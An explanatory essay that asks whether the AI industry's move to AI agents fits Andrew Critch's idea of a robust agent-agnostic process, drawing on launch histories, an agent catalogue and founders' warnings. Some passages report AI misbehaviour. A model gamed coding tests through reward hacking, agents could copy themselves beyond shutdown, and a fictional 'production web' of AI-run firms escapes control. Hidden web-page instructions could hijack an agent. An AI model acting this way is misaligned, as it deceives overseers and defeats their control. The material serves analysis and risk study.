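# The AI industry's move to agents as a robust agent-agnostic process

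## What is a robust agent-agnostic process, and how would the move to AI agents be one?

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever participants carry out its steps, even when something disrupts a few of them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term on 31 March 2021 in a post on the web forum LessWrong titled *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He wanted a way to discuss futures in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person, company or machine is the cause.

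The AI industry's move to agents is a later possible example. By late 2026 nearly every leading AI company was building and selling AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. These companies included some whose founders had warned most about AI. On one view, called the process reading here, competition led the industry to build agents and would have led almost any other set of companies to do the same. A simpler view, the demand reading, is that companies built agents because customers wanted them, as in any market. The two views may not conflict. No published work seems to apply Critch's term to the shift by name, so the case for doing so is a reconstruction from Critch's definitions and other writers' claims about competition.

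### Two meanings of "agent"

In Critch's term, an agent is anyone or anything that takes part in a process, such as a person, a company, a state or an AI system. "Participant" is a safer word for this. "Agent-agnostic" means, roughly, that it doesn't much matter who the participants are. An AI agent is a kind of product, and the shared word is a coincidence. A RAAP can run without any AI agents.

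The definition of an AI agent is less settled. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues call the existing definitions "nebulous". Instead of adding another, they require each product to have four properties. It must be autonomous enough to do most of a task by itself, though it may still consult the user on critical decisions. It must pursue complex goals, which in practice means that it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only converses, it must act on its surroundings, with a choice of tools and permission to change things on a computer. It must also be general enough to handle vague instructions and new tasks. Of the 30 products, 12 are chat applications with such tools, five work mainly through a web browser or directly on the user's device, and 13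 automate workflows inside businesses.

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. So although many companies sell agents, the participants that matter most here are the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general models.

### The walk to the restaurant

Critch describes RAAPs as processes with "a robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps". His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Distract one of them for a moment and the others keep walking, while the distracted one takes steps to rejoin them. That is the robustness. The agent-agnosticism lies in the order of march. People at the front tend to choose the path and people at the back tend to follow, but different people may drift to the front during the walk, and the group gets to the restaurant all the same. "Leader" and "follower"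 are roles, which different walkers can fill. (He adds that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.)

A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, and vice versa. If only one person in a group walking to a restaurant knows where it is, stragglers will still catch up, but the group won't get there if that person goes home. If ten strangers happen to be walking down the same street, any of them might be in front, but nothing brings back one who turns off. An industry can resemble either case. A boom may depend on a single firm's invention, or a dozen firms may have separate plans that happen to coincide. From outside, both can look like a robust agent-agnostic process.

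Critch argues that RAAPs arise from the structure of the interaction. He borrows from sociology the notion of a field, a social arena in which people's surroundings explain their behaviour better than freedom or chance does, and he proposes that mechanisms cause fields and fields cause RAAPs. On this view, mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested participants produce a chosen result, is the way to avoid dangerous RAAPs or create safe ones.

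Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, explained in the comments, as tkgilbert, that he uses "agent-agnostic" for settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular participants do. To understand a failure in such a setting, he would examine the market as a whole before any one firm's actions, asking whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether firms are likely to capture the regulator. He also thought disaster was most likely to come through particular forms of market failure, which might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

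Gilbert's standard is a little easier to meet than Critch's. Critch claims that the outcome stays the same even if you change who does what. Gilbert's claim is about explanation, and the roles in a market could explain most of what happened in it even if one unusual firm could have changed the outcome.

### The production web

Critch's main illustration is a story he calls the production web. Researchers find a way to combine language processing with planning, and competing tech companies use it to build software that assists managers. Soon the software does the managers' work, and in some companies the chief executive's. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they form a web that can run without outside input. Goods become so cheap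 that nobody can make a legal case that consumers are suffering. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing goals at odds with human survival, nobody can stop them, because their facilities are too well defended and people depend on them too much for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

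He then retells the story with changes to the cast.

| Version | Whose work goes to software first | What becomes of money and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers, then engineers | Companies abandon bank-run currencies for digital ones, and auditors lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Engineers, then managers | As in 1a |
| 1c | Managers, as in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business; governments demand fuller reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relent or fall behind |

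All three versions move toward more automation and less human control, and they end the same way. Version 1c is the most instructive because human institutions respond in it. Banks adapt, regulators ask for better information, and some citizens appeal to their governments to shut the web down. The governments find no way to do it short of civil war. Critch observes that the web will escape human control if banks and governments eventually fall behind, regardless of how or when they do.

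These stories are fictional, and Critch chose how they end. Changing the actors while keeping the outcome the same is a good way to explain the concept, but it isn't evidence that a real economy would behave that way, and we can observe only one history, with one set of actors.

Another pair of stories shows such a process outside markets. Two countries build systems to detect each other's attacks and threaten annihilation in return. In one version machines retaliate automatically after a malfunction, and in the other human officers retaliate because a machine has given them false information. The process is the same whether machines or humans retaliate, and Critch identifies it as the deterrence of major threats with major threats.

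### What keeps the process on course

Critch reasons that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going, meaning a mechanism that pushes a system back after a deviation, as a thermostat does with room temperature. (He wondered whether "resilient" might be a better word than "robust", since he meant recovery more than rigidity.) In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. If a company declines to automate, its rivals become faster and cheaper and take its customers. The company then either automates or shrinks, and either way a larger share of the economy becomes automated. This is why software ends up managing the money whether the banks automate or are displaced by automated rivals.

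Critch claims that someone who has found the loop can predict broad features of the future, such as automated systems replacing people, without knowing the details of how it will happen. He warns against treating the process as an agent. It is a pattern in how people respond when they lose business, and it has no plans of its own.

The strength of such a loop depends on the market. One reviewer who admired the post objected that nearly all its scenarios assume that a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change, and always does. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers can turn against a change. The reviewer expected that further work on the scenarios could address most of this. Still, where the loop is weak or slow, a company can spend years resisting the pressure to change, and it may then matter a good deal which company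 it is.

Critch offers two ways to assign the cause if the production web did come about. One is that the combined behaviour of many participants destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant part and none being primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from control, and eventually from existence. He does not see these as contradictory, "any more than chemistry and biology are contradictory", but they point to different remedies. Critch wants both to give each participant a strong preference against pushing humans aside, which follows from the first account, and to lower the competitive pressure and bring in more cooperative ways of dealing, which follows from the second.

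His compatibility claim partly carries over to AI agents. A RAAP consists of people making choices, so the fact that a lab's managers chose to sell agents, for reasons they could state, doesn't refute the process reading. It doesn't support that reading either.

A RAAP need not be harmful, so someone could accept that the move to agents is one and still think it is good. Critch endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for market-like competition among regulatory solutions to AI risk, which he describes as an attempt to set up a RAAP that would protect society. He also admires high-reliability organisations, which he says have many beneficial processes and control loops of this kind. People already disagreed in the 2021 comments about whether competition among AI companies is a dangerous RAAP.

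### Older names for similar ideas

Critch did not claim to be the first to think this way. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had argued that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out the incentives that surround people. They proposed a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations a change in one participant's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why a slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting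 the unit.

A forum post of January 2022, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describes the avalanche point as "essentially the same idea" as Critch's. That is nearly right, though Critch complained that the structural-risk literature paid little attention to control loops. The ideas also differ in whether they can be tested. To call something a RAAP is to claim that it would survive certain changes, which could be wrong. The 2022 post treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, which may or may not be useful but can hardly be false.

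The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had described two more processes like these. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he asked who perpetuates a system that everyone in it hates. He answered with the name of an ancient god, meaning that nobody in particular does. "Ascended Economy?" (2016) tells a story similar to the production web. A battery company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time for good commercial reasons, until algorithms own it and its only customers are other such companies. Alexander said he did not expect the future to look like this. Companies are created to sell things to people, or to other companies that do, so he thought an economy that bypassed people altogether could arise only by accident.

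The most familiar related idea is the race to the bottom, in which any company that keeps its safety standards falls behind those that drop them. Critch counts this as an instance of a RAAP, but notes that later policy work found industries have also raced to the top or to the middle. He thought his term drew attention to the possibility of different participants carrying out the steps of a process, as well as to the forces that keep it going.

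### The argument about AI agents

Nobody in these debates was thinking of AI agents as a product line, but later writers came closer. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) claims that companies will have to rely on AI more and more to stay competitive, and that those that use it best will dominate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the labs, claiming that competition between companies and between countries is "selecting for AIs that are more agentic and autonomous", and therefore more dangerous. Combined with Critch's definition, these claims lead to the following argument.

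1. The frontier labs converged on building and selling AI agents.
2. They did so despite the caution that some of their own founders had expressed.
3. If other participants had filled the same roles, the result would have been the same.
4. Competition corrects deviations: a lab that slows down or stays out either comes back or loses its place to others who carry on.
5. So the shift to AI agents is a RAAP.

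Premises 3 and 4 are roughly Critch's two properties, so there is little left to prove if they hold, but they are hard to establish.

Convergence on its own proves little, because companies can make the same choice without pushing one another into it, just as every kiosk outside a station sells umbrellas on a wet day. Premise 2 is meant to give stronger evidence. It isn't part of the definition, since the walkers were doing what they wanted, but it indirectly supports premise 3. If companies with a professed reason to hold back did what everyone else did, then the convictions of particular founders seem to have had little effect on the industry's direction. This inference fails if the founders' warnings were about something else, or if they had always considered agents compatible with caution.

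In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". This is one person's forecast about releases in general, so it doesn't show why any particular lab built agents.

Premise 3 is about what would have happened over the last few years with different people in charge, so no one can test it directly. The nearest substitute is to compare existing labs that have different founders, owners and home countries.

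Much also depends on how one describes the outcome. "Companies automate more things" is so broad that hardly any industry could fail to do it. "Every lab launches a browser agent in the same month" is so narrow that the argument would fail immediately. A fair description is that, within a few years of one another, the frontier labs all came to sell systems that meet the four criteria of Staufer and colleagues. The time limit is necessary because Critch's stories rely on the word "eventually", and without a deadline a lab that stays out can always be counted as one that hasn't moved to agents yet.

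### Four tests

In 2021, a commenter on Critch's post asked for an investigation of a single RAAP, covering its causes, the empirical evidence that it exists, and how it relates to particular threats. Critch's definition gives four tests for such an investigation.

A robust agent-agnostic process must produce the same outcome across different participants. The more the labs differ in ownership, nationality and professed purpose, the stronger the evidence from their agreement. A single frontier lab that prospered for years without selling agents would be strong evidence against such a process. Another lab's move to agents would be weaker evidence for one, since labs can also agree because they share customers or a technical breakthrough.

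Roles have to be interchangeable, and the evidence to look for is a change of leader. If the company that opened up the market for agents later lost its lead, and the market went on in the same direction, then being first was a position that others could fill. The test fails if everything traces back to one company's invention or one founder's decision, without which the rest would have done something else. (A first mover might still have settled when the shift came, if not whether it came.)

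Testing for recovery after disturbance requires cases where something got in the way, such as a delayed product, a departing leader, or a lab that declined to take part. The walk to the restaurant suggests checking both whether the others kept going and whether the straggler came back. A lab might stay out for good while its rivals take the customers, in which case the industry's course was robust but that lab's was not. Critch's example also involves only one person who is distracted for a while, and the definition does not imply that a process will survive if most of the participants stop at once.

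The last requirement is an identifiable control loop, with evidence that it has operated, such as a lab that held back, lost customers, staff or investment, and then changed course. Without this requirement, an industry could pass the other tests because its labs were all responding to a common cause. Customer demand makes the loop harder to identify, because one lab's move may put pressure on another through customers, or customers may have drawn each lab towards agents separately. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing when each lab would have built agents if it had no rivals. A lab was responding to its customers if it would have built the same agents at the same time anyway, and to a competitor if that competitor's move led it to build them sooner than it thought wise.

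## Did every major lab move to AI agents, and did it matter who led?

By autumn 2026, nearly every frontier lab had released an AI agent, and the leading company had changed several times. Launch dates establish both points but don't explain why the labs moved to agents.

It is harder to say who led, because the first company to show a product may not be the first to release it to the public, and people may end up preferring a competitor's. The table orders products by first announcement and notes how finished each one was.

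| Type of agent | First | Then | Did the lead change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Anthropic, 22 October 2024 (public beta) | Google's Project Mariner, 11 December 2024 (prototype); OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | Probably, by the end of 2025 |
| Coding | Google's Jules, 11 December 2024 (experiment) | Anthropic's Claude Code, February 2025 (preview); OpenAI's Codex, May 2025 | Only if Jules counts as a lead |
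| Always-on personal agents | OpenClaw, November 2025 (free software from outside the labs) | Google's Gemini Spark, May 2026; SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, 11 August 2026 (beta); Meta's Muse, 8 September 2026; OpenAI's Dots, 29 September 2026; Google's Gemini Agent, 8 October 2026 (private preview) | Yes, from OpenClaw to Grok Bot and the start-up Instinct, then to Muse |

### Computer use and coding

Computer use means that a model operates a cursor and keyboard, or a web browser, much as a person would. Anthropic offered it first, in a public beta announced on 22 October 2024 (Anthropic, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Google followed 50 days later, on 11 December (SiliconANGLE, 2024). *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) presented Google's agents as prototypes.

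One of them, Project Mariner, worked through an extension to the Chrome browser. Google's *Sundar Pichai 寄语*, the Chinese edition of the announcement, reports that it scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of complete tasks on real websites, but was slow and not always accurate. It could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, asked before buying anything, and was available only to selected testers. OpenAI's Operator filled in forms and placed orders from a browser in the cloud. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* dates Operator to January 2025 and describes ChatGPT agent as an expansion of it. ChatGPT agent, which had a whole computer to work with, followed on 17 July, the date of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

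An early start in computer use evidently did not secure the market for browser agents. Anthropic and Google announced first, but neither made any of the five browser and device agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025. Those came from OpenAI, Perplexity, Opera, Alibaba and ByteDance. The catalogue listed Claude and Gemini as chat applications with tools.

The lead changed less in coding. Google announced Jules, an experimental coding agent, on the same day as Mariner. Jules would plan and carry out fixes under a developer's supervision inside GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code. Anthropic previewed Claude Code two months later. OpenAI introduced Codex in May 2025, but ETCentric's *OpenAI Debuts Features That Make ChatGPT More Like an OS* reports that it did not become generally available until that October. Google also has Gemini CLI, which works from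 the command line like Claude Code.

Anthropic seems to have kept the lead it took with Claude Code, at least over Google. *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Google's agents, cites Google's own comparison, in which Gemini 4 Argon scored 57.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Coding is therefore weak evidence that leaders are replaceable, because it supports that claim only if an experiment that few people could use counts as a lead.

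### From OpenClaw to Muse

Personal agents are a much better case. The first to attract a following was OpenClaw, free software that people ran on their own computers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who worked for none of the labs, released it in November 2025, and enthusiasts had it manage their inboxes, book restaurants and check them in for flights. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s answer to Claude Cowork* traces the rise of such agents to that release.

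An outsider could do this because an agent consists of a model and a layer of ordinary software around it, which developers call a harness. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* explains how the two work together. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing rules and the history so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The harness also enforces limits, such as which folders the agent may change and when it needs the user's approval.

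Anyone who can program can write a harness, but only a few companies can train a frontier model. So although OpenClaw shows that somebody outside the labs could lead in products, it doesn't show that anybody could have replaced the labs as suppliers of capable models.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Exame's *Por que OpenAI, Apple e Meta estão de olho nos agentes pessoais* (2026), drawing on a report by Axios, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put him in charge of the next generation of personal agents, while OpenClaw continued as an open-source project under a foundation that OpenAI supports. Hiring him did not give OpenAI the lead, because it took about seven more months to announce a personal agent, and several others had done so by then.

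Google moved first among the large companies, with Gemini Spark in May 2026. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) describes it as an agent that keeps working across Google's services even when the user's device is off. According to 字母榜, hardly anyone noticed it. Grok Bot, from SpaceXAI (the part of SpaceX that used to be xAI), had a warmer reception. *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes it as an internal prototype that had spread through the company. Ten days after Grok Bot's launch, Heath wrote in *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026) that Grok Bot and Instinct had dominated his social feeds. Instinct was an invitation-only product that an 11-person start-up had built on an open-source Chinese model.

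Meta then launched Muse, which it had been working on for a long time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so it was not a hurried reply to the summer's favourites. By October, a site that tests assistants on tasks like booking travel ranked Muse first, followed by Hark and Instinct, with Dots among the other contenders, according to Observer's *Will the A.I. Assistant Wars Produce a SuperApp?* (2026). As recently as August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) had described Meta and SpaceX as long stuck in AI's second tier, behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

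OpenAI had opened up the market for chatbots, but with agents it was the follower. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) both described OpenAI's agent, Dots, by comparing it to Meta's Muse. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, accidentally called Dots "Muse" in an interview, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

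People disagree about which big company was first to launch a personal AI agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls Muse the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone". That claim depends heavily on the words "built for everyone", and the rollout began only in the United States. The investor and blogger Siegler thinks SpaceXAI may have been the first of the big players. Gemini Spark predates both companies' agents. On any of these accounts, the first company was not the one that OpenClaw's creator had joined, so the disagreement hardly matters for the question of roles.

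The products closely resemble one another. Muse, Grok Bot and Dots all come with a computer in the cloud, keep working after the user leaves, and ask for approval before certain actions. Muse, for example, asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Dots can do research that nobody has asked for, but OpenAI has blocked it from sending messages or changing anything in that mode. The products differ mainly in who they are for. Meta gives most of Muse away and aims it at household tasks, while OpenAI first offered Dots on its more expensive plans, with a good deal of office work in mind. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

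This meets Critch's standard for interchangeable roles. The project that opened up the field lost its lead, its creator changed employers, and the field kept moving in the same direction with others leading it.

The record is mixed on whether OpenClaw caused everything that came after it. Google had started work on a universal assistant, Project Astra, by May 2024, eighteen months before OpenClaw, so at least the ambition was older. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, predicted in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* that within a year assistants would be constantly running in the background, but this is weaker evidence because OpenClaw was already out by then. Steinberger may well have made the move to agents happen sooner.

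### Shared parts

The labs often did not work separately, so their launches can't all be counted as separate pieces of evidence. The best example is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and software that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It lets a company set up one server through which any compatible assistant can use its calendar or sales database, instead of building a separate connection for each AI platform.

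OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all added support for the protocol, according to Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores*, which also cites an industry estimate of more than 10,000 public servers. OpenAI also required developers who build apps for ChatGPT to use it. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported the protocol. Only six, all of them business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, a Google standard that lets agents communicate with one another.

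Rivals adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which made catching up easier because a connection built for Claude could also serve ChatGPT. Likewise, Google's Jules and the coding editor Cursor now support the file format that OpenAI's Codex uses for a project's standing instructions. More than one company seems able to set standards, although nobody can know whether Google or OpenAI would have produced an equivalent protocol if Anthropic hadn't.

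Some companies' agents also use other companies' models. Google's Gemini Agent can pass tasks to Claude, and Elon Musk has announced that Grok Bot will choose among several models, including Claude. But the field does not depend on Anthropic's models, since Muse runs on Meta's own model and Dots runs on OpenAI's.

The overlap is a reason to distrust accounts of independent discovery. AI Central's *From Chatbot to Command Center* claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all shipped agents for office work within one week of July 2026, having reached the same design independently. But the same article reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork had been generally available since January and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork since June. Only ChatGPT Work was new in July, when OpenAI launched it on the 9th with *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Microsoft can hardly have reached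 its design independently, since Copilot Cowork runs on Anthropic's models and shares the "Cowork" name.

A better example is from February 2026. AI Central's *From Chatbot to Coworker* reports that OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for businesses to manage "AI coworkers", on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could run teams of agents in parallel. Neither company could have built its product in response to the other's launch that day, though either might have chosen its release date to match the other's.

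### Who had an agent, and who did not

The most careful count of agents is the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues. They used language models to help find 95 candidates and kept 30. Each of the 30 met their four criteria for agency by 31 December 2025, was important in at least one way, such as drawing 10,000 searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion, and could be used by the public for general tasks without programming. The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the agents. They asked every developer for corrections but got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

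The catalogue includes only agents, so it can't show what share of companies make them, but it is useful for looking up particular companies. OpenAI has five entries, Google three and Anthropic two. In 2024 or 2025, 24 of the 30 products either came out or received a major update that made them more agent-like.

Five entries come from companies incorporated in China: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. They are the strongest evidence for the claim that different participants reach the same outcome, because they answer to a different government and run their own models instead of relying on American ones. Of the five, only Z.ai had published a safety framework, compared with three-quarters of the American entries. The researchers warn that other Chinese developers may have safeguards that they don't document publicly. Even so, companies seem to have built agents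 whether or not they had published a commitment to safety.

Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Apple had not launched agents by the end of 2025. Meta and the successor to xAI did so within the next nine months. Among large AI developers, DeepSeek and Apple are the most likely exceptions to the move to agents, though DeepSeek publishes models that others can build into agents.

Apple is a borderline case. In June 2026 its software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). Apple released a rebuilt version of its assistant, Siri, that September. Exame counts it as a rival to Muse and Grok Bot, whereas Hindustan Times' *Apple finally built a smarter Siri* describes it as a chatbot that has yet to become an agent. The new Siri can act on its surroundings by operating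 Apple's own iPhone apps and some from other developers, but it doesn't use websites on the owner's behalf.

### Agents in name only

Companies had an obvious reason to call old products agents once the word was fashionable, and some did. The Decoder complains that Microsoft spent months labelling "glorified prompt templates" as agents. It says automation carries out a plan already written by someone, whereas an agent also makes the plan. By that standard, even prominent products may not qualify. AgentKit, a drag-and-drop kit for building agents, is one of OpenAI's five entries in the catalogue, but *Recap OpenAI DevDay 2025* describes what OpenAI calls agents there as essentially workflow automation.

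Autonomy also varies within a single product. Staufer and colleagues grade it from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. An assistant's ordinary chat may be at level 1, while its research mode reaches level 3 or higher. Business platforms are at level 1 or 2 while someone is designing an agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 once it is running. In practice, though, a December 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, summarised by The Decoder, found that simple, tightly constrained systems with close human oversight still dominated.

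Some real agents also lack the label. OpenAI marketed o3 as a reasoning model, but when someone asked it to analyse an image, it searched the web, wrote code to zoom in and searched again before answering, though nobody had laid out those steps.

The convergence doesn't depend on counting doubtful cases as agents, as long as the shared outcome is defined as a system that meets the four criteria. Without the 13 business workflow platforms, the catalogue still has 17 products, including agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and all five Chinese developers. Three of the 17 are the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. Without those as well, the three American labs still have Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

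A stricter test is whether the agent keeps working while its user is away. Some business platforms could already do this in 2025, starting work when an email arrived or a database changed. Among the large American developers, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and OpenAI announced personal agents of this kind between May and September 2026. By July, Anthropic had a beta that let Claude Cowork sessions continue with no device online. Apple had nothing comparable. A catalogue that closed in December 2025 is too old to show whether the Chinese labs now have such agents.

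## What had the founders warned about, and did building agents go against it?

Building agents went against very little of what the founders had said. Most of their warnings were about AI in general or the pace of its development, and selling agents contradicts neither. It contradicts only warnings that AI systems should not act for long without human direction.

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published in May 2023. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who joined Microsoft the following year. Someone can agree with that statement and still think it safe to let today's models do tasks such as booking a flight.

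| Founder | What the warnings were mainly about | Nearest thing to a warning about autonomy | An agent his company released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI in general, and a race late in its development | A temporary limit on planning, November 2023 | Operator, January 2025 |
| Amodei | AI in general, and competitive races | Doubts about rewarding AI only for results, March 2023 | Computer use, October 2024 |
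| Musk | AI in general, and pace | None that is clear | Grok Bot, August 2026 |
| Hassabis | AI in general, and pace | Worry about controlling more autonomous systems, April 2025 | Gemini Spark, May 2026 |
| Suleyman | The spread of powerful technology | Autonomy as an obstacle to containing AI, 2023 | Copilot Actions, April 2025 |

### Altman's temporary limit

OpenAI had made autonomy part of its goal. Its 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI warned of a race in the last stages of development that would leave too little time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This might apply, for example, if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.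 Neither the warning nor the promise rules out selling agents, and the promise is missing from the company's newer principles, according to index.vn.

Altman came closest to setting a limit on autonomy in November 2023, at OpenAI's first developer conference. According to Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, its reporter asked him which actions OpenAI was comfortable letting GPT-4 take on the internet. Altman answered that, for now, clear and direct actions were fine but anything involving high-level planning was not. Twenty months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which planned its own steps and was meant to handle complex tasks from start to finish. This is the clearest case of a founder's company exceeding a limit he had set on autonomy, though he had set it provisionally and for a weaker model.

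In 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI discussed agents in more detail in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They warned of "adoption races". In their example, a software company suspects that a rival is using coding agents without supervision. It does the same to avoid losing customers, and soon every firm's code is open to attack, although each would have preferred to go slower. The researchers also warned that people might become unable to shut agents down, either because society depended on them as it does on the electric grid or because an agent had copied itself to places people couldn't reach.

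That is very close to Critch's idea, and it came from employees of OpenAI, which was about to sell coding agents. But the paper describes a race among the businesses that use agents, whereas the process reading is about the labs that make them. The paper also doesn't conclude that OpenAI should refrain from building agents. It presents them as likely to be broadly useful, proposes seven practices for making them safer, and takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

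ChatGPT agent followed much of their advice. It asked for confirmation before a purchase, required the user to watch while it sent an email, refused to make bank transfers, and let the user interrupt it at any time. OpenAI still said that the product's "overall risk profile is higher", partly because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page might trick it into sharing private data. On launch day Altman advised against using it for high-stakes tasks or with much personal information until OpenAI had studied it "in the wild". PC Gamer (2025) complained that OpenAI seemed content to let its users find out how dangerous it was.

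Altman had defended this approach three months earlier at the TED conference. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, he called agents "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced". He argued that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are fairly low. He said people could choose not to use agents, but AI systems were going to be clicking around the internet whether or not everyone was comfortable with it. He may have believed agents were dangerous, but he never suggested that OpenAI might not build them.

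### Amodei and the case for releasing early

Amodei's early research was about agents that go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with five colleagues before he joined OpenAI, uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate problems such as how to stop it from knocking over a vase or cheating on the measure of its success. He treated these as problems to solve on the way to useful agents.

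Anthropic, the company he went on to lead, was cautious about AI in general and about competition. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems, with possibly catastrophic results. It leaves open whether future systems will act independently or only provide information for people.

The same essay's discussion of training is more relevant to autonomy. A developer can reward a system for achieving an outcome, by whatever means, or for following steps that human experts understand and approve. Anthropic thought that training only on approved steps might be the simplest way to avoid many of the dangers of advanced AI, because a system would gain nothing by deceiving people or acquiring resources along the way. Anthropic seems to have moved away from this when it trained models to write code. In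 February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with the preview of Claude Code, and it reported that the model sometimes wrote code that merely satisfied the tests. It attributed this to reward hacking in training, where a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. The 2023 essay had associated this sort of problem with rewarding outcomes. However, the essay had expressed a hope, and Anthropic had not promised to train models in only one way.

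When Anthropic released computer use, it argued that an early release was the cautious choice. *Developing a computer use model* explains that the feature mostly made it easier for Claude to apply skills it already had. The model remained at AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's category for systems that don't need its stronger safeguards. A future model with catastrophic potential might become more dangerous if it could operate a computer, so Anthropic judged it better to introduce the ability now and deal with the safety problems before the stakes were too high. The model was still limited, scoring 14.9% on the OSWorld test, where people generally score 70–75%. Seven months later, Anthropic applied its stronger Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

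This argument compares adding computer use now with adding it later. It leaves out the option of never adding it, so it rests on the assumption that models will eventually operate computers. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want the feature, which it expected to make a huge range of new applications possible. It listed six companies already trying it, including Canva and DoorDash.

Amodei was looking forward to autonomous AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published eleven days before Anthropic released computer use, he imagined AI that could take on a task lasting days or weeks and complete it by itself, as a smart employee would. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he put autonomy first among the dangers, meaning AI systems that escape human control. He proposed remedies including better training, monitoring and transparency laws.

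### Musk and the pause letter

Elon Musk's record looks the most contradictory, because he had been warning about AI for years. In 2015, he and two organisations gave $7 million for research on preventing problems with AI (Vanian, 2016). In March 2023, he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter came out. He launched it that July and described it as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

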